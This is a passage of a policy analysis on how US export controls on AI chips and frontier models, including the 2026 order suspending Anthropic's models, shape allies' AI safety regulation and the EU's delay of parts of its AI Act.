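| Imports 2,000 chips | No licence in practice | Licence | No licence, if the exporter reports as required |
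| Rents 500 to a Chinese AI developer (7.9 million TPP) | No licence | No further licence | No licence |
| Rents 1,000 to a Chinese AI developer (15.8 million TPP) | No licence | Licence for this use | Licence for this use |
| Rents 1,000 to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No licence | No further licence | No licence |

If the company plans the larger rental when it orders the chips, its supplier needs the licence before shipping them. If the company decides on the larger rental later, it must apply for the licence itself. A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies on this scale has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the start of the rule, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The last row reflects an exemption for commercial recommendation systems, which BIS does not consider a comparable threat to national security.

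Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes the result as a two-tier market that favours American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This is true of imports, but an American owner gets no special treatment when it rents to a large Chinese customer. The advantage on imports could still matter a good deal, because a local operator that has to wait for licences may lose customers to an American competitor. Singapore would then depend on American companies for its data centres as well as its chips.

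Every data centre in the example has to check who ultimately owns its customers, but none has to show that the models those customers train are safe, whether or not Singapore requires safety tests.

Singapore has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, but its response suggests how an ally might behave. Its ministries said they did not condone companies using Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, and the government was already investigating Megaspeed. Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, was in talks with Washington about how the rule would work. On the same day, Teo promoted a proposal with Norway and Finland for practical steps on AI safety, including incident reporting. This was one day after the rule came out, too soon to judge its effects,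 but Teo evidently saw no conflict between asking for chips and calling for more work on safety.

### Whether chip access has depended on AI safety law

Differences in AI safety law cannot explain which countries the Diffusion Rule placed in its top group. All 27 EU members are subject to the AI Act, yet ten were in the top group and 17, including Poland and Portugal, were not. Britain and Australia were also in the top group, though neither had a general AI law. BIS had chosen countries whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

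Disagreement within the American government also suggests that China is the main concern. The Treasury Secretary had accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A country's access to chips may therefore change with relations between Washington and Beijing, even if its own policies stay the same.

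One important exception is the social media post of August 2025, in which Trump threatened countries with both tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports over their digital taxes and regulations. He was complaining about taxes and platform laws, but his wording was broad enough to cover an AI law too. The November 2026 rule did not carry out this threat against Europe, since none of the five countries it added is in the EU.

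The evidence is not enough to conclude that the United States was using chips to punish Brazil for a digital law. The rule treats Brazil exactly like the other four countries on that list, and BIS gives the risk of diversion as its reason for all five. Brazil's inclusion is still more suspicious than that of the others, because the Megaspeed affair was about South-East Asia and the United States had put a tariff on Brazil in July after an investigation that covered its digital policies.

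Fear of losing chips might also lead allies to hold back on AI safety rules even without a formal condition, but it does not appear to have done so in the EU. The EU clearly worries about access, since Viola made it the main request. Yet it began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, only about five weeks after joining Pax Silica without a guarantee. That would have been an obvious time to delay if this fear affected AI safety policy.

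Dependence on American chips therefore leads allies to follow US policy mainly on export controls, checks on data centre customers and protection against theft. An ally could meet these conditions without having any AI safety rules, or fail them despite strict safety rules if it let chips reach China. The two kinds of policy overlap a little. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect their hardware from cyberattack, and more secure data centres would help them comply. A government that knows who is renting thousands of chips could also more easily identify developers of frontier models. Where chip policy affects AI safety, it is more likely to add controls than remove them, whereas Trump's trade threats push allies to regulate less.

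Congress may extend this pressure to what allies sell. ABC News reports that a Senate bill would compel countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. ASML would be among the companies most affected. The informal assurance the EU received before joining Pax Silica would not bind Congress.

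## Dependence on American frontier models

Customers of the leading American models are more exposed to US policy than buyers of chips. A German data centre can keep using the chips it already has if Washington stops further sales. Model customers usually send each request over the internet to servers that run the model, and never receive a copy, so their access can end within hours. In June 2026 this happened to every user of Anthropic's two most capable models, after the US government ordered the company to keep foreigners from using them.

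### The order of 12 June

The two models were Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Fable 5, a related model that Anthropic had released to the public with safeguards against misuse. On Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

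Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a reported way around Fable's safeguards. It considered the problem minor and said competitors' public models could do the same things. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. The government published neither the letter nor its evidence at the time, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

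On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the organisations it could now supply were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. None of the listed conditions concerned an ally's laws. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In a post quoted by Fortune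 (2026), he said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

### Why lawyers called the order new

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter was much broader than earlier ones. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the main differences.

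| Question | Earlier American practice | The letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| What is controlled? | Goods, software and technology, and under the unenforced Diffusion Rule a model's weights | The model itself |
| What counts as an export? | Handing over the software or technology | Letting a foreigner use the model remotely |
| Who needs permission? | Usually sellers to particular customers or countries | Anyone giving access to any foreign person, anywhere |

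Lutnick cited two legal powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under its export regulations, it can also require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a controlled item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for this second concern. But it knows of no precedent for requiring a licence on that basis for every foreigner, including those from allied countries such as Denmark.

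American export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. If Fable 5 is technology, the department should be able to name the item it is needed for, but Lutnick did not name one in his letter.

The most important change for allies is the treatment of remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that renting distant computing power is not an export. That advice also covered software used remotely, and companies had relied on it for years. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau did not already have that power. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes propose a law just to remove doubt about what existing law allows.

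An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its authority. After Lutnick withdrew the controls, a court had less reason to decide whether it had. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on remote access does not settle the question either, since it covers chips and servers, not models. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the order appeared to be "a significant new application" of export controls and raised questions for the whole American industry.

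By Farrell and Newman's reasoning, the United States has a chokepoint only where it can legally order companies to shut foreigners out. If Lutnick reads the law correctly, the Commerce Department now has that power over AI models. It may have that power in practice even if he is wrong, because few lawsuits end within 18 days, and Anthropic complied with the order the same day despite disagreeing with it.

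### How allies responded

The European Commission objected within two days that the controls "should not be discriminatory", as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported. The objection was fairly narrow, since it would still allow controls that treated European and American users alike.

The British government was more cautious. A minister told the House of Lords that it was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation closely, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their launch, and Anthropic lists it among the outside bodies that spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards. The order still covered all foreign nationals, which would include the institute's British staff.

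The leaders of the G7 happened to meet at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomats on a possible scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Delegates raised it mainly with Lutnick, around the opening dinner. They had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies. A trusted country could share a model with its own evaluators and banks, but a trusted company would get access only for itself, and its government might get none.

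President Macron pressed hardest in public. He told reporters that he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and warned that American AI firms might lose value if access to their products could be switched off like a light (Newsday). He also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a session on access to frontier models. The G7 Research Group describes the session as the first of its kind.

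At the summit, G7 leaders promised to coordinate more closely on advanced AI and asked financial officials and cybersecurity experts to study its effects on the economy (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). They did not set up a trusted partner scheme. When Lutnick used the same phrase in his letter nine days later, the partners Anthropic named were all American.

Europe had trouble getting access to Mythos even before the order. Reuters reported in mid-June that no European bank had access to it, although experts feared that attackers could use such a model against banks. It also reported that the EU wanted access to study the risks. Allied access to models of this kind was still an issue at the NATO summit in July. Lifting the order restored public access to Fable 5, but it did not entitle any ally to a model that Anthropic supplied only to selected organisations.

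### Controls from July to November 2026

After June the administration controlled access mostly through requests. It had already asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model, and on 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

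*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that such requests amount to licensing. The president's June executive order had set up a voluntary process and expressly disclaimed any mandatory one, but after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could be sure it was safe to refuse. The argument is persuasive about the incentive but may overstate the effect on OpenAI, because a source told Axios that the company had started working with the administration on the release before Anthropic switched off its models.

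Officials reportedly finished the details of the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article, noted in mid-October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the government must approve the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes. The White House calls participation voluntary, but if CNBC's sources are right, a European bank that wants early access needs the White House's approval as well as the developer's.

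Britain temporarily lost its privileged position in September, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that the request applied "because they’re American companies" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and supplied it only to American organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

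On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), with no immediate comment from the White House or either developer. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two press reports, so the interruption was probably longer.

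The trusted partner scheme made no visible progress, and by mid-October the EU still had no guarantee of access to American models. The withdrawal of the June order and the reversal over Britain are inconsistent with Reiners's statement at the time that American controls on frontier models had "only tightened" since the G7 summit. But access had become less predictable, which may be nearly as bad as tighter controls for a government planning its AI policy.

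### When a government withholds access

The US government has restricted allies' access to frontier models in two documented cases, neither of which was a response to an ally's regulation. In June the stated concern was a weakness in one company's safeguards, and in September it was the order in which governments should test new models. Britain, the country most affected in September, had no law on frontier AI.

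The EU did not weaken its rules in response. The Commission's power to fine model developers took effect on 2 August as planned, about a month after Fable 5 returned.

British policy fits the idea of American influence better. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced his plan, which included no frontier AI bill, on 12 October, one day after the reported reversal. Ministers had just spent weeks negotiating with Washington over early access. A government in that position might well avoid anything that could upset the talks.

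However, the government had almost abandoned the bill in December 2025, months before anyone lost access to a model, so the September request cannot explain the original decision. At most, it helps explain why ministers stuck to that decision after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents had increased the pressure for a law.

The restrictions also gave supporters of regulation a new argument, whereas American trade threats were meant to discourage regulation. In the Lords debate in June, a peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in Britain.

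### When a developer holds back a product

Developers can withhold a product without any instruction from Washington, because a country's rules would cost them more than they expect to earn there or because they hope to get the rules changed. The best-known European cases date from 2024. In June, Apple announced that it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, and it released them there the following spring. Meta did not offer EU users the versions of its Llama models that could interpret images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main difficulty was with data protection law, which restricts training on Europeans' posts.

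Neither case was mainly about AI safety rules. The companies' later behaviour suggests that most large American developers have found those rules tolerable. Most signed the EU's code of practice, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 in Europe when fines under the AI Act were only a month away.

Market size may protect the EU here more than it protects Britain. Suppose safety rules would cost a developer €200 million a year, whatever its sales. If it earns a profit of €1 billion a year in the EU before that cost, it will comply and stay. If it earns €150 million in Britain, the same rules would make it lose money there. These figures are invented, and a British testing law might cost developers far less, since they already voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test their models. But expensive rules are more likely to drive developers out of a smaller market, unless it copies a larger market's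 requirements so that developers can do the work once.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, warned that a law could lose Britain its access to frontier models. He could have meant that developers would choose to withhold their models or that Washington would make them do so. If developers are the risk, Britain has a reason to make the law cheap to comply with. A threat from Washington would be harder to deal with, because even a cheap law might offend the administration.

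Real business decisions are also hard to distinguish from bargaining tactics. A company that delays a product in Europe can blame regulation when the product is late or still being translated. The evidence that regulation caused a delay would be stronger if a developer released a model in otherwise similar markets, withheld it only where a safety duty applied, and released it there once the duty ended.

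### When evaluators need a developer's cooperation

Outsiders can test a model before its release only if the developer lets them. An ally's evaluators therefore have a direct reason to stay on good terms with American companies and with the US government, which can tell those companies to stop allowing the tests.

Britain's institute has done well under this arrangement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and evaluators in several countries use its testing software, Inspect. But it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and since the September episode it can no longer take early access for granted. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies. Those that rely on voluntary access to American models have the same weakness, and they usually lack the reputation that helps Britain.

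In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted the lack of a legal right to test models among ten gaps in British policy. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

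The Lords debate provided a possible example of such a disagreement. The peer who wanted a power to block launches said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of both Anthropic models, and that the company had released them regardless. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, which said that no tester had found a method that defeated all of Fable's safeguards, and that it expected narrower failures. British policy left Anthropic to judge whether those failures were serious enough to delay the launch.

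This dependence could weaken regulation in two ways. Evaluators might soften their criticism so that a developer will invite them back, although there is no sign that Britain's institute has done so. Ministers might avoid passing a law in case it damages a relationship that works. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Narayan is willing to regulate if that would help to keep access, which treats the law as a means of keeping access.

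A legal duty to submit models for testing could make access more secure, but how much depends on who is withholding the model. It would work best against a reluctant developer, which would have to allow the tests or give up its British customers. It might also have helped in September, when the White House made a request rather than an order, because Anthropic could have replied that British law required it to share the model before selling it in Britain. The duty would be no use against an export control like the one in June, because the developer would have to break American law, break British law or leave the British market, and it would almost certainly leave.

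Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, want the institute to rely less on early access to models. They suggest that it help build up Britain's private testing industry, which they say contributes more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and do more research on questions such as how to verify what AI developers are doing. Both proposals seem worthwhile, but ministers couldn't use either to find out what an unreleased American model can do.

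### The "kill switch" debate

Some European lawmakers concluded from the June shutdown that the United States had a "kill switch" for European AI, and that the EU needed AI of its own. The term "kill switch" implies both that Washington can cut Europe off and that it might do so to get its way on something else, such as regulation.

Reiners thinks the fear is overblown. He argues that an administration wanting to coerce its allies has less self-destructive methods than ordering the country's most profitable companies to stop serving customers. In his view, the order was a hasty reaction to a reported flaw, and officials used export controls because they had no other tool. Rasser (2026) makes a similar point about the lack of options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Just Security expected more one-off private orders unless the government adopted broader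 AI safety rules.

The details support this account of the motive. The order shut out Americans as well as foreigners, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A government planning to pressure Europe would presumably have found a way to keep the model available to Americans and told the Europeans what it wanted. Some observers suspected a domestic quarrel instead, because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that hostility to Anthropic does not fully explain the order.

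Even an improvised cutoff can deny foreign customers access to a model. European customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days regardless of why Lutnick acted. He kept the option of doing it again, and the government now has more practice.

The argument from self-harm has also become weaker since June. Shutting down a public model used worldwide is very expensive for its developer. Supplying a new model to American organisations first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, costs much less, because no foreign customer has built anything on it yet and American customers lose nothing. Washington could keep allies weeks or months behind this way without much harm to its own companies. A delay would be a milder threat than a shutdown but a more believable one, so *T* is smaller and *p* is larger in the bargaining model.

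An ally deciding on a safety rule should care more about how much the rule adds to the risk of losing access to American models than about the total risk. If a government estimates that losing the models would cost €40 billion and that the chance of losing them next year is 5 percent, its expected loss is 0.05 × €40 billion, or €2 billion. A testing law that raised the chance to 6 percent would raise the expected loss to €2.4 billion. The law would be responsible for only €0.4 billion of that, so a minister who blamed it for the whole amount would overstate its cost sixfold.

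The June shutdown was good evidence about the 5 percent risk of a cutoff, because few people had expected Washington to cut off a commercial model at all. It didn't help much in estimating the extra 1 percent risk from having strict AI laws, since the order applied both to countries with such laws and to countries with none.

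## Why the EU delayed part of its AI Act

With the AI Omnibus, the EU changed a binding AI law more than any other US ally did in 2025 or 2026, so the Omnibus is the best single test of whether American pressure alters such laws. It is also well documented, because officials published drafts, members of the European Parliament voted on the record and lobbyists put their demands in writing. Critics of the Omnibus see it as a surrender to Washington and the American technology industry. The lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards were late, and companies could not easily prepare for the original deadline without them.

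### What moved and what stayed the same

The European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Member states agreed on their position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees backed their own version five days later by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May. Parliament passed the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have taken effect.

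The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new deadlines. The main ones are:

| Part of the AI Act | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
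| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the general-purpose model rules | 2 August 2026 | No change |

Postponing the high-risk rules will have effects well after December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus, allows a type of system that is lawfully on sale before the rules start to stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version for years. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

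Some duties also became lighter. Companies that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Most AI in machinery will fall under machinery safety law instead of the AI Act's high-risk rules.

The new bans make the law stricter. They cover systems built to produce the forbidden images and general image generators that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The Commission had not proposed any such bans. Member states and Parliament added them in March 2026, two months after the Commission began investigating X over sexual images made with Grok. European lawmakers used a bill meant to simplify the AI Act to impose a new duty on companies, including American ones, during a trade dispute.

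The law also strengthens the AI Office, which now has sole responsibility for most AI systems built by the same company or group as their underlying general-purpose model. These should include ChatGPT and Gemini. The office can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and charge companies up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU would probably not have given the office more power if it were trying to satisfy Washington, though American developers may prefer one regulator in Brussels to 27 national ones.

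### American pressure and industry lobbying

The most direct evidence of American influence is a Financial Times report from 7 November 2025, twelve days before the proposal. A senior EU official told the newspaper that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible changes to the AI Act and other digital laws, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Considering Delaying Full Implementation of AI Act by a Year* (2025). Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* also attributed the delay partly to American pressure.

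"Engaging" could mean that American officials asked for the delay, or only that European officials told them about a decision they had already made. The official did not say which provisions they discussed. The Commission's proposal did not postpone the duties that had applied to frontier models since August 2025. PYMNTS reported that the draft would have given the most advanced models a one-year grace period, which would have been a large concession to American developers. But it probably confused frontier models with high-risk uses, because it gives August 2026 as the start date for the frontier-model duties.

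American companies asked for a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with lobbying papers and finds many close matches. The two groups, which campaign against corporate lobbying, say the digital industry spends €151 million a year on EU lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on it in 2025.

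A close match does not prove that lobbying caused the change, since lobbyists and officials may have been responding to the same problem. Which demands failed also matters. The table follows five demands from the proposal to the final law. The last, from the European branch of the American industry group CCIA, was to lengthen a grace period the Commission had already proposed.

| Demand | Made by | Commission's proposal | Final law |
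|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the whole AI Act | Meta | No | No |
| Start the high-risk rules at least 12 months after standards are published | DIGITALEUROPE | 6 or 12 months after standards or other tools are ready, with a final deadline for each group | Fixed dates, the same as the final deadlines |
| Abolish registration of AI systems in public databases | DIGITALEUROPE | Only for systems whose suppliers judge them not to be high-risk | Registration kept, in a simpler form |
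| Allow use of sensitive personal data to correct bias in all AI systems | Google | Yes | Yes, where strictly necessary |
| Give existing systems 12 months to start marking AI-generated content | CCIA Europe | 6 months | 4 months |

The industry did better with the Commission than with Parliament and the member states, which cut back several of its gains. If Washington influenced the law, it most likely did so while the Commission was drafting the proposal, which is also when the reported contacts took place.

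American lobbying is hard to separate from European lobbying. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) says that the association had led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025 and that its proposals reflect broad industry consensus. Its members include all the largest American technology companies as well as European ones, so its position papers could reflect what either group wants.

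But many businesses that wanted a delay had no obvious American connection. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered the general-purpose model rules. According to a March 2026 briefing from the European Parliament's research service, telecoms companies wanted the high-risk rules to start a full year after the standards were ready, and a federation of small firms wanted the rules to wait for both standards and official guidance.

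### The missing standards

The high-risk rules set goals for AI systems, such as accuracy and resistance to attack, and leave the technical details to standards written by European standards bodies. If a company's hiring program meets an officially recognised standard, the law presumes that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Without a standard, the company has to devise its own tests without knowing whether regulators will accept them. Some products also need approval from an outside assessor, whom national authorities must first authorise.

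In 2025 the standards and many of the institutions were not ready. The preamble to the AI Omnibus gives this as the reason for the delay, as do the Commission's slides in a Council of the EU document. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the extension reasonable, according to the research service.

This explanation fits the pattern of the delay better than American pressure does. The EU postponed the part of the Act that companies could not easily comply with, but kept to its timetable for the general-purpose model rules, which did not have the same problem by August 2026. Developers had been able to follow the code of practice since July 2025, and the AI Office was already in place as the only enforcer.

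Late standards are only part of the explanation, though. The preamble also lists late guidance, some of which was the Commission's responsibility, so the Commission had helped create the problem it was now solving. Late standards also do not explain the lighter duties on staff training, which the Commission estimated would save businesses €222.75 million a year, more than half of the €429.5 million in administrative savings from all its amendments to the Act.

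Parliament and the member states also went further in delaying the rules than the missing standards required. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules earlier if the standards and other tools were ready. The final law instead sets fixed dates, as CCIA Europe had requested, so even if the standards arrive early, the rules will not start until the latest dates the Commission's proposal would have allowed. The advantage is that companies know when the rules will start, and slow work on standards can no longer postpone them automatically.

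The Commission regarded the amendments as technical, so it did not carry out an impact assessment. An assessment would have compared the delay with alternatives, such as a shorter postponement or interim guidance, and given official reasons for rejecting them.

### The Draghi report and pressure from member states

The EU had decided to simplify its rules before Trump returned to office. In September 2024, two months before Trump won the presidential election, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that heavy regulation could put EU companies at a disadvantage to those in other blocs, and that successive laws raised compliance costs and made it harder to enter a market.

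The Commission took up this argument in its February 2025 work programme, where it promised a set of simplification laws, including one on digital rules by the end of the year. In the same programme, which it adopted ten days before Trump's memorandum on foreign regulation, it withdrew the AI Liability Directive. Poland made digital simplification a priority in June, while chairing meetings of EU ministers. In October the leaders of all the member states asked the Commission to produce ambitious proposals quickly.

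Many national governments also had reason to want more time, because they had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules. A delay spared them the embarrassment of missing their own deadlines.

### How competition can weaken a rule without a demand

In the bargaining model, competition lowers *V*, the value of a rule to the government. Suppose a rule on hiring software prevents €5 billion of harm and costs European companies €3 billion, so *V* is €2 billion. The United States then drops a similar rule, and European officials come to believe that strict rules at home will cost another €2.5 billion in lost investment. *V* falls to −€0.5 billion, and the government abandons the rule without being threatened.

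Even a smaller fear of losing investment can make later threats more effective. If officials expect to lose only €1.5 billion, *V* is €0.5 billion and the government still keeps the rule, but a weaker threat would now make it give way, as in the earlier example of lobbying by a government's own companies. Only officials' beliefs about investment have changed, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Competition is a plausible motive for delaying the high-risk rules because they affect European banks, hospitals and employers that use AI. An American bank can adopt a credit-scoring system for its American customers without meeting the EU's requirements, while its European rival has to wait for a system that complies. The argument is weaker for companies that develop AI, because the Act still applies to them if they move to the US but keep their European customers.

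The competition argument for relaxing the AI safety rules is weaker still. By the count Nagrath cites, only one of the 12 developers probably covered by those rules, Mistral, is European. Relaxing them would have helped Mistral a little and its American competitors much more. Competition would therefore explain which rules the EU delayed almost as well as the missing standards would.

However, competing with the United States is different from reacting to a change in American policy. Congress had never passed a general law like the EU's on hiring or credit software, and Biden's order put few direct duties on private companies that used such software, so Trump's revocation of the order did little to widen the gap between US and EU rules in these areas. Draghi was already worried about that gap while Biden was president, though Trump's enthusiasm for deregulation may have made European leaders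 worry more about it.

The costs the Commission identified were also small. Savings of €429.5 million a year are less than €1 per EU resident. That figure covers only administrative work. It leaves out investment that might go elsewhere, which Draghi's supporters fear most and which is much harder to measure.

### Applying the four checks

The first check is whether Washington asked for the change, and the AI Omnibus partly passes it. The EU official's remark suggests that the two sides discussed the AI Act, but no published American request singles out the high-risk rules. The most specific known request about European AI rules was the April 2025 letter on the code of practice for general-purpose models.

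The plan to simplify digital law predates Trump's August 2025 threat of new tariffs over digital rules. The Commission was still defending its timetable for the high-risk rules in July, and proposed postponing them in November, after the threat. But other changes could also explain the delay. By November the deadline was four months closer than in July, the standards were still missing, and European leaders had just demanded simplification.

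Domestic causes were probably enough to produce the delay, so the third check counts against American influence. European companies wanted the delay, member states supported it, and 88 percent of the members of Parliament who voted for or against the law were in favour. Consumer and digital rights groups objected, and more than a quarter of those taking part in the vote abstained, but this opposition was too weak to suggest that the law needed American pressure to pass.

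The case for American influence is weakest on the fourth check, whether the EU met demands that only Washington made. The EU gave American developers no special exemption, added new bans and strengthened the regulator that supervises those developers. The law also did not visibly improve relations with Washington. On 24 July 2026, the day the EU published it, Trump promised an immediate Section 301 investigation.

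American pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to reopen a law it had recently defended. It is much less likely to have determined which part the Commission postponed. Without Trump, the EU would probably have delayed the high-risk rules anyway, perhaps a little later or for a shorter time.

The general-purpose model rules are the most important evidence for this conclusion, because they fall most directly on American developers and they stayed on schedule. They may also have stayed on schedule because Washington did not push very hard to postpone them. Most of the large American developers had accepted the code of practice, and the administration had aimed its trade threats elsewhere. The EU's refusal to delay the rules therefore shows that it did not offer a delay without being pressed, but not how it would respond to a serious threat over them.

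### Whether the rules will have much effect

A government can also yield to pressure by keeping a law but barely enforcing it. Washington had asked for softer enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, and the Commission could also go easier on AI developers without a public vote. Soares reports that researchers and campaign groups, worried about this, wrote to the Commission's leaders before August 2026, urging them to use their new powers "with confidence and resolve".

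The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a developer just for refusing to provide information.

The office is short of people to use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates advanced models, or about three for each of the 12 developers Nagrath counts. A Commission official told Soares that the same unit has 38 staff and the regulation and compliance unit has 34, out of 145 in the whole office. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New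 AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

That would bring the two units to roughly 110 people. The research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The preamble to the AI Omnibus calls for adequate staff but leaves funding to the EU's normal budget process. The staff shortage could weaken enforcement even if EU officials are not afraid of Trump, so weak enforcement would not by itself be evidence of American influence.

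The AI Office's first steps do not look especially timid. It sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, about three weeks after its powers began, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready.

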